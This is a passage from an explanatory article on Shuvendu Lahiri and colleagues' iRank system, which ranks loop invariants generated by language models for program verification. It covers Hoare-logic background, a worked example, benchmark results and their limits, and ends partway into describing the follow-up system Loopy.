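# Shuvendu Lahiri's work on ranking loop invariants generated by language models

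## What is a loop invariant, and why does a proof need one?

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input. Loops make this hard because a loop may repeat three times or three billion times, and a single proof has to cover every case. The proof does this with a loop invariant, a statement about the program's variables that stays true however many times the loop repeats. Large language models can write loop invariants, but many of their attempts are wrong, so each one has to be checked.

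*Ranking LLM-Generated Loop Invariants for Program Verification* (Chakraborty, Lahiri and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to reduce this checking. It describes iRank, a small model trained to sort a language model's attempts so that the likely correct ones come first. iRank only reorders the attempts, and a separate program does the proving. The paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on natural language processing. Its nine authors were all at Microsoft Research, with Saikat Chakraborty listed first and Shuvendu Lahiri second.

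### The three conditions

A proof about a piece of code starts from two statements: a precondition, which the proof assumes before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must hold when the code ends. Together with the code, they form a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds when the code C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Hoare introduced the idea in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, with the braces around the program instead of the statements. Hoare pointed out that his rules give no basis for proving that a program stops. Because a triple only makes a claim about runs that finish, a loop that runs forever satisfies every triple.

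For code without loops, a proof can go through the instructions one at a time. That fails for a loop, because nobody knows in advance how many instructions there will be. The way out is a single statement, I, that describes the situation at the start of every pass. For a loop "while B do S", where B is the test that keeps the loop going and S is the code it repeats, I has to meet three conditions:

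1. It holds on entry. The precondition implies it: P ⇒ I.
2. Every pass preserves it. If I and B hold before one run of S, then I holds after that run: {I ∧ B} S {I}.
3. It is strong enough on exit. Once the test B has failed, I implies the postcondition: I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q.

The symbol ⇒ means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The three conditions apply mathematical induction to a program. The first establishes the invariant before the loop starts, the second carries it from each pass to the next, and the third uses it to prove the desired result. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023), which Lahiri and Chakraborty co-wrote, emphasizes that the argument is local, since proving preservation requires examining only the loop body, not the rest of the program.

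*On Scaling Data-Driven Loop Invariant Inference* (2019) calls a statement a loop invariant if it meets the first two conditions, and a "sufficient" loop invariant if it also meets the third. Chakraborty and colleagues use "loop invariant" only for statements that meet all three.

### A worked example

To illustrate their method, Chakraborty and colleagues use a small problem by the name of FiB-8, which comes from the test set of an earlier invariant-finding tool. In ordinary notation the program looks like this:

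```
i = 0, a = 0, b = 0, and n is at least 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    either   a = a + 1 and b = b + 2
    or       a = a + 2 and b = b + 1
```

The task is to prove that a + b = 3n at the end. The program may choose either branch on any pass, so we can predict only the sum of a and b, not their individual final values. A human reader can easily see why the sum is 3n, because the loop runs n times and adds 3 to it each time. A formal proof has to express that reasoning as an invariant, and several natural attempts fail.

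| Candidate | Holds on entry | Preserved by each pass | Implies a + b = 3n on exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b = 3n | no, if n is positive | no | yes |
| i ≤ n, and if i = n then a + b = 3n | yes | no | yes |
| a + b = 3i | yes | yes | no |
| i ≤ n and a + b = 3i | yes | yes | yes |

The first candidate is simply the postcondition. It fails before the loop has done anything: with n = 5, the sum a + b starts at 0, not 15. (It fails preservation too, since each pass raises the left side by 3 and leaves the right side alone.)

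The candidate "i ≤ n, and if i = n then a + b = 3n" fails the preservation check, even though it is true at the start of every pass in every run of the program. It also holds on entry and gives the right answer on exit. But take n = 1, i = 0, a = 7 and b = 0. The candidate permits these values because it doesn't constrain a and b until i = n. One pass later, i = 1 and a + b is at least 10, but the candidate is true only if a + b = 3. No run of the program ever has a = 7 with i = 0, but the preservation check may assume only what the candidate itself states. True statements often fail in this way, and *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016) notes that such a statement can become provable when combined with others that support it. Here the missing supporting statement is a + b = 3i.

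On its own, a + b = 3i passes the entry and preservation checks because both sides start at 0 and grow by 3 in each iteration. It fails the exit check because it sets no upper bound on i. For example, i = 5, n = 2 and a + b = 15 satisfy it and end the loop, but the sum should be 6. Language models do make this kind of mistake. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, asked ChatGPT-4o for the invariants of a similar loop. The model found the right relation between the variables but left out the upper bound on the counter.

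The proof uses the last candidate, which combines the two pieces. On entry, i = 0, which is at most n because n is at least 0, and a + b = 0 = 3i. During a pass, the test guarantees i < n, so i + 1 is still at most n because both are whole numbers. Whichever branch the program takes, a + b and 3i both rise by 3. On exit, the test has failed, so i is at least n. By the invariant, i is also at most n, so i = n and a + b = 3i = 3n.

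OpenAI's gpt-4 produced exactly this invariant after two failed attempts. The older gpt-3.5-turbo needed many more attempts, and its answer had an extra clause for the case i > n, which never arises. Both answers are correct. A problem can have many correct invariants, so comparing a new candidate with a known solution can't replace checking the conditions.

### Checking is mechanical, finding is not

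A computer can do all of this checking by itself. For the preservation condition, a verifier works backwards through the loop body, replacing each variable with the expression that the program assigns to it. In the first branch of FiB-8, the requirement that i ≤ n and a + b = 3i after the pass becomes the requirement that i + 1 ≤ n and (a + 1) + (b + 2) = 3(i + 1) before it. This leaves only a formula about integers. Chakraborty and colleagues pass such formulas to Z3, an automatic logic solver of a type called SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories"). Z3 looks for values that make the condition false. The condition holds if there are none, and otherwise the values form a counterexample, like the one with a = 7 above.

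Linear formulas only add, subtract, compare, and multiply by fixed numbers, and a known procedure always reaches a yes or no answer for them. Of the 541 problems in the 2023 study, 496 are linear. Another 27 multiply variables by one another. No procedure can decide every integer formula of that kind, so a solver may stop without an answer or run out of time. The remaining 18 use arrays.

Finding an invariant, however, is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether a suitable invariant exists. Shoham (2018) proved in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* that this is true even for the simple arithmetic of FiB-8. The proof starts from a program that takes a positive number x and uses repeated addition to compute y1 = x² in one loop and y2 = 2x² in a second. The program then asserts that y2 = 2y1. The assertion is always true,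 but no linear invariant can prove it. After the first loop, the reachable values lie on a curve, while a linear formula can only describe finitely many flat-sided convex regions. Since the curve has infinitely many reachable points, some region must contain two of them, and because it is convex, it also contains the straight line between them. Suppose the two points are x = 2 with y1 = 4, and x = 4 with y1 = 16. Halfway between them is x = 3 with y1 = 10, which no run reaches. From there, the second loop ends with y2 = 18, but the assertion holds only if y2 = 20. Any linear formula that covers all the reachable states therefore also includes a state that violates the assertion after the second loop.

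Shoham then runs this program side by side with an arbitrary two-counter machine. If the machine halts, the program stops too, and a finite list of linear cases describes everything that can happen. If the machine never halts, the argument about the curve applies and no linear invariant exists. A method for deciding whether a linear invariant exists would therefore decide whether any given two-counter machine halts, which is impossible. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, September 2026) proves that the problem remains undecidable even when the invariant at each program point must be a single conjunction of linear inequalities, and that six numerical variables suffice.

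Monniaux also notes that one can still list all possible candidates, check them one by one, and stop at the first that passes. This search eventually finds an invariant if one exists, but otherwise it never ends.

That is the crudest form of guess and check, in which an unreliable source proposes invariants and a sound checker accepts or rejects them, so a bad guess can waste time but cannot lead to a false proof. The guesses can come from anywhere. *A Data Driven Approach for Algebraic Loop Invariants*, by Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, derives them from runs of the program. (Rahul Sharma was later one of the iRank paper's nine authors.) In the paper's example, x and y start at zero, and each pass of a loop adds 1 to y and then adds y to x. One recorded pass gives the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) for x and y, and the method guesses, among other equations, that x = y. The solver rejects this with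 the counterexample x = 3, y = 2. With that pair and a few more from further passes, the only equation that fits is 2x = y + y², and the solver accepts it.

Language models suit this arrangement because a model may be wrong nine times out of ten and still be useful, as long as someone has the resources to reject the wrong answers. With Z3 alone, rejecting them takes computing time. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and F*, a language in which people write programs together with proofs about them, are only partly automatic. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that with these tools, a person can also spend time on a proof that cannot succeed because the invariant is wrong.

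Researchers had been automating the guesses for decades before language models. Symbolic methods work from the text of the program. Abstract interpretation, which dates from 1977, fixes a family of statements in advance, such as a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and computes a correct invariant of that form. It often relies on heuristics, and according to Monniaux these can miss an invariant that exists within the family. Other symbolic tools use a solver to try out combinations of ready-made conditions. Other methods, such as that of Sharma and colleagues, learn from counterexamples, and *Probabilistic Guarantees for Practical LIA Loop Invariant Automation* (2024) adds a probabilistic guarantee of finding an invariant for a large class of linear loops. From 2018, researchers also trained neural networks specifically for the task, for instance by reinforcement learning on a graph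 of the program. According to Li and colleagues, the weakness of these older approaches is that they need either fixed templates or large amounts of training data. A general-purpose language model can start from the problem and a short instruction.

### A proof is only as good as its specification

An invariant helps to prove a given postcondition, but it does not show that the postcondition is the right one. Suppose the user of FiB-8 wanted a to end at n and b at 2n, but wrote only the weaker condition a + b = 3n. With n = 1 the program can finish with a = 2 and b = 1, which is wrong for this user, yet the proof above is still valid. Hoare said from the beginning that the method can show that a program does what its user intends only if the user can describe those intentions rigorously as assertions.

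Lahiri's research covers both formal specifications and proofs. The project page at Microsoft Research lists iRank under proof synthesis, next to work on proofs in F*. Projects that turn informal requirements into formal specifications are under a separate heading.

The second group is the subject of *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, March 2026). Lahiri argues that a key bottleneck today is the lack of specifications, without which verification tools have nothing to check programs against. He writes that researchers applying language models to verification mostly try to make verification succeed "for given programs", rather than to capture what a user wants from code that does not exist yet. He cites two papers for this, one of them his own, and the description also fits iRank.

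His opening example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants every copy of a repeated number removed and expects 1, 3, 4. A model that writes the code will pick one reading, and a proof can only confirm that the code matches whichever reading the specification uses.

Specifications that look careful can be wrong too. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But an empty result always satisfies it, so a program that always returns an empty result would pass verification. An automated test of the specification caught the gap. Such tests need examples of correct behaviour, and ultimately only the user can say what counts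 as correct. So one of Lahiri's systems, TiCoder, shows users small test cases on which different versions of the generated code give different results, and users pick the outcome they want. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, though the study used only benchmark problems.

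## How does the ranker work, and what does the verifier contribute?

Once the specification is fixed, the time guess and check takes depends largely on how many wrong candidates the verifier rejects before it reaches a correct one. Chakraborty and colleagues want to reduce that number, partly because calls to Z3 take much longer for problems with many variables or with variables multiplied together. But they give more weight to the time that Dafny or F* users can lose on a wrong invariant.

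Proofs in such languages take even experts a long time. Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, recorded eight specialists at Microsoft Research, six of whom maintain or design the languages they were using. Those who worked in F* needed between 14 and 45 minutes on average for small tasks such as binary search, and called the verifier more than three times a minute. The others used Verus, a verification language for Rust programs, and started from finished code. They still spent about 60% of their time on the proof, which in Verus mostly means loop invariants. One of them struggled for most of a task with an invariant about subranges, then rewrote it and it worked immediately. The study supports the authors' concern, but it did not measure how much of this time was spent on invariants that could never have worked.

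A ranker needs the language model to produce a whole list of candidates before it can sort them. Without a ranker, a program can check each candidate as soon as the model produces it and stop at the first success. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that generating candidates costs almost nothing compared with checking them. They acknowledge that where generation is the expensive part, iRank will save Z3 calls but may not save money.

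### An earlier ranker for programs

Lahiri had already worked on a similar problem for ordinary code. He co-authored *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system called CodeRanker. Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, solved about 4% of the tasks in a difficult test set with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per task, it produced at least one correct program for 24%. To benefit from the extra attempts, a user needs a way to pick out a correct program. The usual way was to run the programs on test cases, but then someone has to write the tests, install whatever the programs depend on, and protect the computer from code that might delete files.

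CodeRanker predicts whether a program is correct without running it. To create its training data, the researchers had language models write 100 programs for each task, ran them on the tests, and recorded the results. They then trained CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on code and English text, to estimate the probability that a program correctly solves a given task. The training labels also covered how a program failed, such as by crashing or giving the wrong output. Rankers trained on these distinctions did better than those trained only on "correct" and "wrong".

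On 600 validation tasks, CodeRanker's top-ranked program was correct 39.6% of the time, compared with 26% for a single attempt by Codex. The researchers had limited these tasks to ones that Codex solved at least once in 100 attempts. On 5,000 harder test tasks, the success rate rose only from 3.8% to 4.5%.

CodeRanker was better at recognizing programs that would crash than programs that would run and give a wrong answer. The language models in the 2023 study could write candidate invariants without syntax errors, so a ranker for invariants has to deal mostly with mistakes in logic, which were harder for CodeRanker to recognize.

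### The training examples

iRank learns from a set of triples, (p, I⁺, I⁻). Here p is a problem, I⁺ is a set of candidates that the verifier accepted for it, and I⁻ is a set of candidates that failed. The problem is a piece of text that gives the precondition, the effect of one pass through the loop, and the postcondition as logical formulas. Chakraborty and colleagues used formulas instead of C code because different tools translate C into logic in different ways, and they did not want the ranker to depend on any one translation.

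The candidates come from the language models and from LoopInvGen, an earlier invariant generator that Rahul Sharma helped to develop. LoopInvGen is useful as a second source because each training problem needs at least one correct invariant, and the language models did not find one for every problem. The authors divided the problems into five groups and trained five rankers, each on four of the groups. They tested each ranker on the remaining group so that it could not do well simply by memorizing the answers.

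### Why raw similarity is not enough

A neural network works on numbers, so iRank first needs to turn the problem and the candidates into vectors, which are lists of numbers. For this it uses an existing embedding model from OpenAI. The authors tried two: text-embedding-ada-002, which turns any text into 1,536 numbers, and the larger davinci-similarity, which produces 12,288. (OpenAI has since withdrawn the larger model, so Chakraborty and colleagues offer their stored vectors for download.)

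The standard way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. According to OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002* page, embeddings can measure how related two pieces of text are. One could therefore skip the training and rank candidates by how close their vectors are to the problem's vector.

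A wrong invariant can be just as related to the problem as a correct one. In FiB-8, the correct invariant was "i ≤ n and a + b = 3i". Replacing ≤ with < barely changes the text but makes the invariant false on entry when n = 0. The candidate "a + b = 3n" also fails, even though it repeats the postcondition, which is part of the problem's text. An invariant is correct if it meets three logical conditions, whether or not its wording resembles the problem.

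In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) tested how well embeddings detect small differences of this kind. They collected 939 short Python programming tasks, each with an English description, one working program, and up to four copies of that program, each with one deliberate bug. Half the bugs changed only one character. They used 23 embedding setups to search for the program closest to each description. The best setup put a working program first for 33.1% of tasks, and text-embedding-ada-002 did so for 10.4%. Choosing at random among the five versions would have succeeded about 20% of the time.

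When Kapoor and Khan removed the buggy copies, the best setup found the right program for 99.3% of the tasks. The embeddings were very good at finding code on the right subject but poor at separating working code from buggy code. Candidate invariants for one problem are all on the same subject, so a ranker has to separate correct ones from incorrect ones. Python functions differ from logical formulas, but Chakraborty and colleagues also found that untrained embeddings sorted invariants no better than chance.

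A better general-purpose embedding may not solve this, because different tasks need different kinds of similarity. Someone who just wants a sorted list can treat two sorting programs as alike even if they use different methods, but someone studying the methods can't. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 14 embedding models for code and found that models that kept more information about style and structure tended to be worse at grouping programs by what they do. iRank needs an even narrower kind of similarity, in which a candidate is close to a problem only if it proves that problem.

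### From vectors to a score

iRank tries to create this kind of similarity by training a small network on top of the embeddings. The embedding model itself stays as it is. If x is the vector of the problem and y is the vector of a candidate, the network Ψ ("psi") turns them into two new vectors:

x′ = Ψ(x) and y′ = Ψ(y)

The network has three layers, and the same network, with the same learned weights, transforms both vectors. The score of a candidate i for a problem p is then the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the new vectors:

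σ(p, i) = |x′ · y′| / (‖x′‖ ‖y′‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths. Taking the absolute value keeps the score between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one. Training therefore pushes the vectors of wrong candidates toward a right angle with the problem's vector, because a vector pointing in the opposite direction would also score 1.

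During training, each candidate has a target t, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is the average of the squared errors:

L = average of (σ(p, i) − t)²

Training adjusts the weights of Ψ to reduce this loss over 20 passes through the training data. The authors call the method contrastive because it moves correct invariants closer to their problem and wrong ones farther away. They took the idea from search engines that learn to place a question close to the passages that answer it.

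Here is an example with three candidates for FiB-8, using invented vectors of two numbers each instead of 1,536. Suppose the network turns the problem into x′ = (1, 0).

| Candidate | Correct? | y′ | Cosine | Score | Target | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b = 3n | no | (−7, 24) | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.078 |
| a + b = 3i | no | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.360 |
| i ≤ n and a + b = 3i | yes | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.040 |

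For the last candidate, the dot product is 1 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 4, and the lengths are 1 and 5, so the score is 4/5 = 0.80. The average loss over the three candidates is (0.078 + 0.360 + 0.040) / 3, or about 0.16. Most of it comes from "a + b = 3i", so the next adjustment would mainly be meant to lower that candidate's score.

To rank the candidates, iRank sorts them from the highest score to the lowest. The correct invariant moves from third place to first, followed by "a + b = 3i" and then "a + b = 3n". The order is already perfect although the loss is well above zero, since a good ranking only requires the correct candidate to score higher than the others. (The paper's description of the ranking step mentions cosine similarity without the absolute value. In this example, the order is the same either way.)

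The targets are unknown for a new problem, but iRank doesn't need them. It embeds the problem and the candidates, passes the vectors through the trained network, and sorts the candidates by score. It never tests whether a candidate holds on entry to the loop or still holds after an iteration. The score is a guess based on patterns in earlier examples, and it can only use information that the embedding has kept. If the embedding gives "i < n" and "i ≤ n" almost the same vector, the network has very little information for telling them apart.

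### Where the verifier comes in

The verifier's verdicts provide the labels for the ranker's training data. After the ranker scores and orders the candidates, the verifier checks them from the top down until one passes. In the experiments, the language model generated candidates for each problem until one passed the verifier, for at most ten minutes.

The authors describe the scoring in between as "purely neural". That makes iRank suitable for tools like Dafny and F*, where checking a candidate may require a person. If the ranker called the verifier to compute scores, it would require the effort it is supposed to save.

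This design also leaves much of the verifier's information unused. When Z3 rejects "a + b = 3i", its counterexample shows that an upper bound on i is missing, but iRank's training gives the candidate a target of 0, the same as a useless one. CodeRanker had benefited from learning how programs fail, and the three conditions would provide similar labels for invariants, but the 2023 paper does not report trying this.

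iRank also gives the language model no feedback, such as error messages or counterexamples, so the model cannot use one failed attempt to improve the next. Ranking cannot help if none of the candidates is correct.

Keeping the ranker separate means that its mistakes cannot make a false proof pass, because the verifier checks every candidate the same way. If iRank had given "a + b = 3i" a score of 0.95 and put it first, Z3 would have rejected it and then checked the correct invariant, so the mistake would have added one call. Even a ranker trained on faulty data, or built to favour wrong candidates, could not make a false proof pass. The proof does depend on the verifier being sound and on the formulas describing the program accurately.

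CodeRanker has no such protection. It chooses a program without running it, so if it ranks a wrong program first, the user may receive that program. Inala and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their approach, which they describe as "not sound".

A bad ranking can still do harm. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a correct invariant is not guaranteed to rank high, and recommend studying the ranker in the setting where people will use it. If the verifier goes through the whole list, it will eventually reach the correct candidate, provided that Z3 can decide each check. But a person working in F* may have the patience for only five attempts, and would abandon the proof if the correct invariant were sixth.

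## How much checking did the ranker save?

Chakraborty and colleagues tested iRank on problems from a public collection of 940 invariant problems that comes with LoopInvGen. They limited the prompt and answer together to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 512 reserved for the answer. That left 541 problems short enough to use, most of them linear, with between 2 and 90 variables each.

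The candidates came from gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4, so the results apply to language models of 2023. The prompts were zero-shot (they had no worked examples) and asked for "a necessary and sufficient invariant" in a fixed format, with no explanation required. Each model produced candidates until one passed the verifier or ten minutes ran out.

gpt-3.5-turbo solved 250 problems and gpt-4 solved 188, but OpenAI's rate limit allowed only about a tenth as many samples from gpt-4, so these totals don't show that it was worse. gpt-4 needed an average of 39 candidates for each problem it solved, compared with 190 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

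For each solved problem, the version of iRank that had not been trained on that problem sorted the candidates. The researchers then counted how many candidates the verifier would have to check before reaching the correct one.

### Where the correct invariant ended up

The table below gives the median position of the correct candidate and V@1, the share of solved problems in which that candidate came first. The figures for random order are averages over 100 shuffles. "Word overlap" is TF-IDF, a standard text search method that scores two texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight.

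| Order of the candidates | gpt-3.5-turbo: median rank | gpt-3.5-turbo: V@1 | gpt-4: median rank | gpt-4: V@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model produced them | 62 | 5.2% | 9 | 17.6% |
| Random | 31 | 8.0% | 5 | 31.9% |
| Word overlap | 24 | 17.6% | 3 | 32.0% |
| Raw embeddings, ada | 31.5 | 11.2% | 5.5 | 26.6% |
| Raw embeddings, davinci | 32 | 10.4% | 5 | 27.7% |
| iRank, ada | 5 | 28.0% | 2 | 44.7% |
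| iRank, davinci | 4 | 29.2% | 2 | 44.7% |

With gpt-3.5-turbo's candidates, iRank lowers the median from 31 in random order to 4 and raises V@1 from 8.0% to 29.2%. With gpt-4's, the median falls from about 5 to 2 and V@1 rises from 31.9% to 44.7%. The gain comes from the training, since raw embeddings showed no statistically significant difference from random order. The choice between the two embedding models also made no significant difference.

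Word overlap put more correct candidates first than the raw embeddings did, although it is a much cruder method. (Its percentages for gpt-4 may contain a mistake. The reported figures for the top one, five and ten places are 32.0%, 45.6% and 53.6%, which match whole numbers of problems out of 250 but not out of 188.)

The mean rank reflects the total number of checks better than the median does, because a few problems whose correct invariant is far down the list can account for much of that total. Compared with random order, iRank reduced the mean from 95 to 34 for gpt-3.5-turbo (64% fewer checks) and from 20 to 12 for gpt-4 (41% fewer).

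V@5 matters most to someone who gives up after five attempts. The ranker raised it from 19.2% to 52.8% for gpt-3.5-turbo and from 52.1% to 74.4% for gpt-4. Even with the ranker, this person would miss the correct invariant in almost half of the problems that gpt-3.5-turbo had solved and about a quarter of those that gpt-4 had solved.

### Why random order is the fair comparison

In their conclusion, Chakraborty and colleagues compare iRank with the original output of the language models. This makes the improvement look larger, because the original order is the worst possible. Generation stopped at the first success, so the correct candidate is always last on the model's list. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the correct candidate has a median rank of 62 and a mean rank of 190. Reversing each list would put the correct invariant first without using any information about the problem.

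Shuffling a list of n candidates moves the last one to position (n + 1)/2 on average. The mean list length for gpt-3.5-turbo is 189.78, so the expected position is 95.4, and the authors' shuffles gave 95.35. Shuffling can't improve a model's guesses, so this halving comes entirely from where generation stopped. Only the further drop, from 95 to 34, can be credited to iRank.

On FiB-8, the example with a + b = 3n, gpt-3.5-turbo failed 144 times before it produced a correct invariant. iRank moved that invariant from 145th place to 8th. Random order would have put it 73rd on average, so the ranker clearly helped. gpt-4 produced a correct invariant after 2 failures, and iRank moved it from 3rd place to 2nd. Random order would also have put it 2nd on average, so here iRank did no better than chance.

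The stopping rule also makes the test unlike real use. It required the verifier to check every candidate as it was generated, and a ranker is supposed to avoid those checks. A user who wants to rank first would have to decide in advance how many candidates to generate. A short list might contain no correct invariant, while a long one might contain several, which would make it easier for the ranker to put one near the top. The authors did not test lists of a fixed length, so their figures show how well iRank sorts but not exactly how many checks a user would save.

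### What the percentages count

All the V@K figures cover only the problems that the language model solved. For gpt-3.5-turbo, that was 250 of the 541 problems, so a V@1 of 5.2% means 13 problems, and iRank's 29.2% means 73, or about 13% of all 541. For gpt-4, which solved 188, a V@1 of 44.7% means 84 problems, or about 16% of the 541. Ranking did not change the number of solved problems.

In the 13 problems that gpt-3.5-turbo solved at the first attempt, the list has only one entry, so every method ranks the correct candidate first. In the other 237 problems, iRank put the correct candidate first in 60, or 25%, while random order would do so in about 7, or 3%. On these problems, the ranker's advantage over chance is even larger than the table suggests.

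The unsolved problems matter more for the total amount of checking. There were 291 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 353 for gpt-4, and a ranker saves no checking on them, because the verifier has to reject every candidate regardless of order. The reported savings exclude these problems.

Some of the unsolved problems may have had no solution, because no invariant can prove a false assertion. Kamath and colleagues collected programs from the sources listed in LoopInvGen and found that 86 of the 555 with a single loop and a single function could violate their own assertions. Chakraborty and colleagues do not report how many of their 541 problems were of this kind.

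### Fewer calls, but how much time?

Researchers still describe iRank mainly as a way to reduce verifier calls. *VeruSteer* (2026), which presents a system that learns which error to repair next in a Verus proof, describes it this way. Counting calls is an established way to compare invariant finders. Si, Naik and colleagues counted them in *Code2Inv* because running times depend on hardware and software. They called the count "an imperfect metric" but a relatively objective one.

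A call to Z3 took very little time in the 2023 experiment. In the model's own order, gpt-3.5-turbo's lists needed 190 checks and 7.33 seconds on average, or about 0.04 seconds per check. iRank has to embed every candidate before it can sort them, including the ones that the verifier will never reach. The authors measured what this does to the total, in mean seconds per solved problem:

| Order | Embedding | Ranking | Verification | Total, gpt-3.5-turbo | Total, gpt-4 |
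|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 0.83 |
| iRank, ada | 1.29 | 0.06 | 1.64 | 2.98 | 0.71 |
| iRank, davinci | 9.17 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 10.93 | 2.80 |

(The first three columns of times are for gpt-3.5-turbo.)

With the smaller embedding model, ada, iRank cut verification time by more than half for gpt-3.5-turbo's invariants, but computing the embeddings took up most of the time saved. Total time fell by 0.69 seconds, or 19%, for gpt-3.5-turbo and by 0.12 seconds for gpt-4. With davinci, which gave the best rankings, the whole process took about three times as long as checking in random order.

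Whether the ranker saves time depends on how long each check takes. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the ada version avoids about 57 checks per problem and adds 1.35 seconds of embedding and ranking, so it saves time if the average check takes longer than about 0.024 seconds. The davinci version avoids 61 checks but adds 9.65 seconds, so it saves time only if the average check takes longer than about 0.16 seconds, four times as long as in the experiment. If each check took a full second, either version would save more than 50 seconds per problem.

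This estimate assumes that all checks take about the same time, which is not quite true. For gpt-4, the davinci ranker needed an average of 12 checks and the ada ranker 13, but verification took 0.74 seconds with davinci and 0.44 with ada. Chakraborty and colleagues present these timings only as an illustration, because network delays and OpenAI's rate limits also affect them.

These times exclude the time the language model takes to generate candidates, which Lahiri and his coauthors assumed to be close to zero. If generation takes minutes, saving 0.69 seconds of checking hardly matters.

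Later experiments have counted more of the work involved. In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, models trained to reason before they answer, on a related set of C programs. The models received counterexamples from Z3 after a failure and needed only 1.00 to 1.37 proposals per problem on average, which leaves almost nothing to rank. Each problem took between 14 and 55 seconds, including the model's time. *InvBench* (2025) measures how often a model's invariants speed up verification. Claude-sonnet-4's did so in 8.8% of cases, or 22.1% with the best of 16 samples.

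### Repeated candidates

A language model that produces 190 candidates will often produce the same one in different forms. For instance, "i ≤ n" and "n ≥ i" are equivalent, so once the verifier has rejected one, there is no need to check the other. iRank may therefore have been mostly pushing down large groups of repeated mistakes. To test this, the authors used Z3 to find candidates that were true for exactly the same values of the variables, removed the duplicates, and ranked the rest with the ada version.

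| | Mean rank, all candidates | Mean rank, no duplicates | V@10, all candidates | V@10, no duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, random order | 95.35 | 65.24 | 25.2% | 31.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, iRank | 38.78 | 18.79 | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| gpt-4, random order | 20.23 | 13.99 | 65.4% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4, iRank | 13.18 | 8.73 | 81.4% | 86.7% |

The drop in the random-order means implies that nearly a third of each model's candidates were duplicates. Removing them reduced the number of checks random order needed, but iRank still needed fewer. For gpt-3.5-turbo, iRank's advantage grew from 59% fewer checks than random order to 71% fewer. So iRank can distinguish candidates that differ in meaning.

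However, removing duplicates with Z3 is not a practical way to save calls, because each new candidate has to be compared with the earlier ones. A list of 190 could require almost 18,000 comparisons, and checking all 190 as invariants would be far less work.

### Limits of the experiment

Language models give different answers when asked the same question again, and the authors used only one run of each model. They take some confidence from iRank beating random order and raw embeddings in both runs, but the paper doesn't estimate how much the results would vary if the models were run again.

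The authors also do not claim to have the best method for finding invariants, and older tools were strong competitors. *The 6th Competition on Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2019) reports results for seven solvers on 829 invariant problems in linear integer arithmetic. The winner, a version of the solver CVC4, solved 592 of them, or 71%, and LoopInvGen solved 512, or 62%. In the 2023 experiment, gpt-3.5-turbo solved 46%. These percentages are not directly comparable because the problems were different, but they are no evidence that the language models had overtaken the older tools.

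A more serious gap is that the authors tested no Dafny or F* users, the people the ranker was supposed to help most. They used Z3 on small single-loop problems. They also treated checking as going down a list, whereas a person may learn something from a failed proof and repair the invariant instead of trying the next one. It is still unknown whether a median rank of 4 would save such a person much time.

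It is also unclear how well iRank would do on problems unlike those in its training data. The authors do not report whether they kept near-identical problems together when dividing the collection into five groups. Microsoft's *NeuralInvariantRanker* (2024), the code release for iRank, includes the five groups but no explanation of how the authors formed them. If two problems differ only in their variable names or constants, and one is in the training data, the ranker may recognize the other's solution without having learned anything general.

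An experiment by Si and colleagues suggests that this kind of overlap can help. They made 100 variants of each program in their collection, for example by renaming variables or adding statements, and trained their invariant finder on 90 of them. It needed fewer Z3 queries on the remaining 10 than an untrained version did. Si and colleagues saw this as a benefit, since programmers often change a program slightly and have to verify it again. But it also means that iRank's reported gains could be too high for a loop that resembles nothing in the training set. Keeping all variants of a problem in the same group and retraining the five rankers would show whether they are.

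## Have later systems found better uses for the verifier's answers?

iRank's training treats "a + b = 3i" as simply wrong, although it is half of the correct invariant for FiB-8. In November 2023, a team that included Lahiri and five other iRank authors presented Loopy, a system that keeps such half-right statements. Kamath and colleagues describe it in their paper on finding loop invariants with language models.

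### Keeping the parts that work

Loopy works on C programs and checks the model's answers with the verifier Frama-C. It prompts the model for a list of separate statements instead of one long formula. It requests up to 15 of these lists and checks each one as a whole. If none passes, it pools the statements from all the lists and looks for a subset that works.

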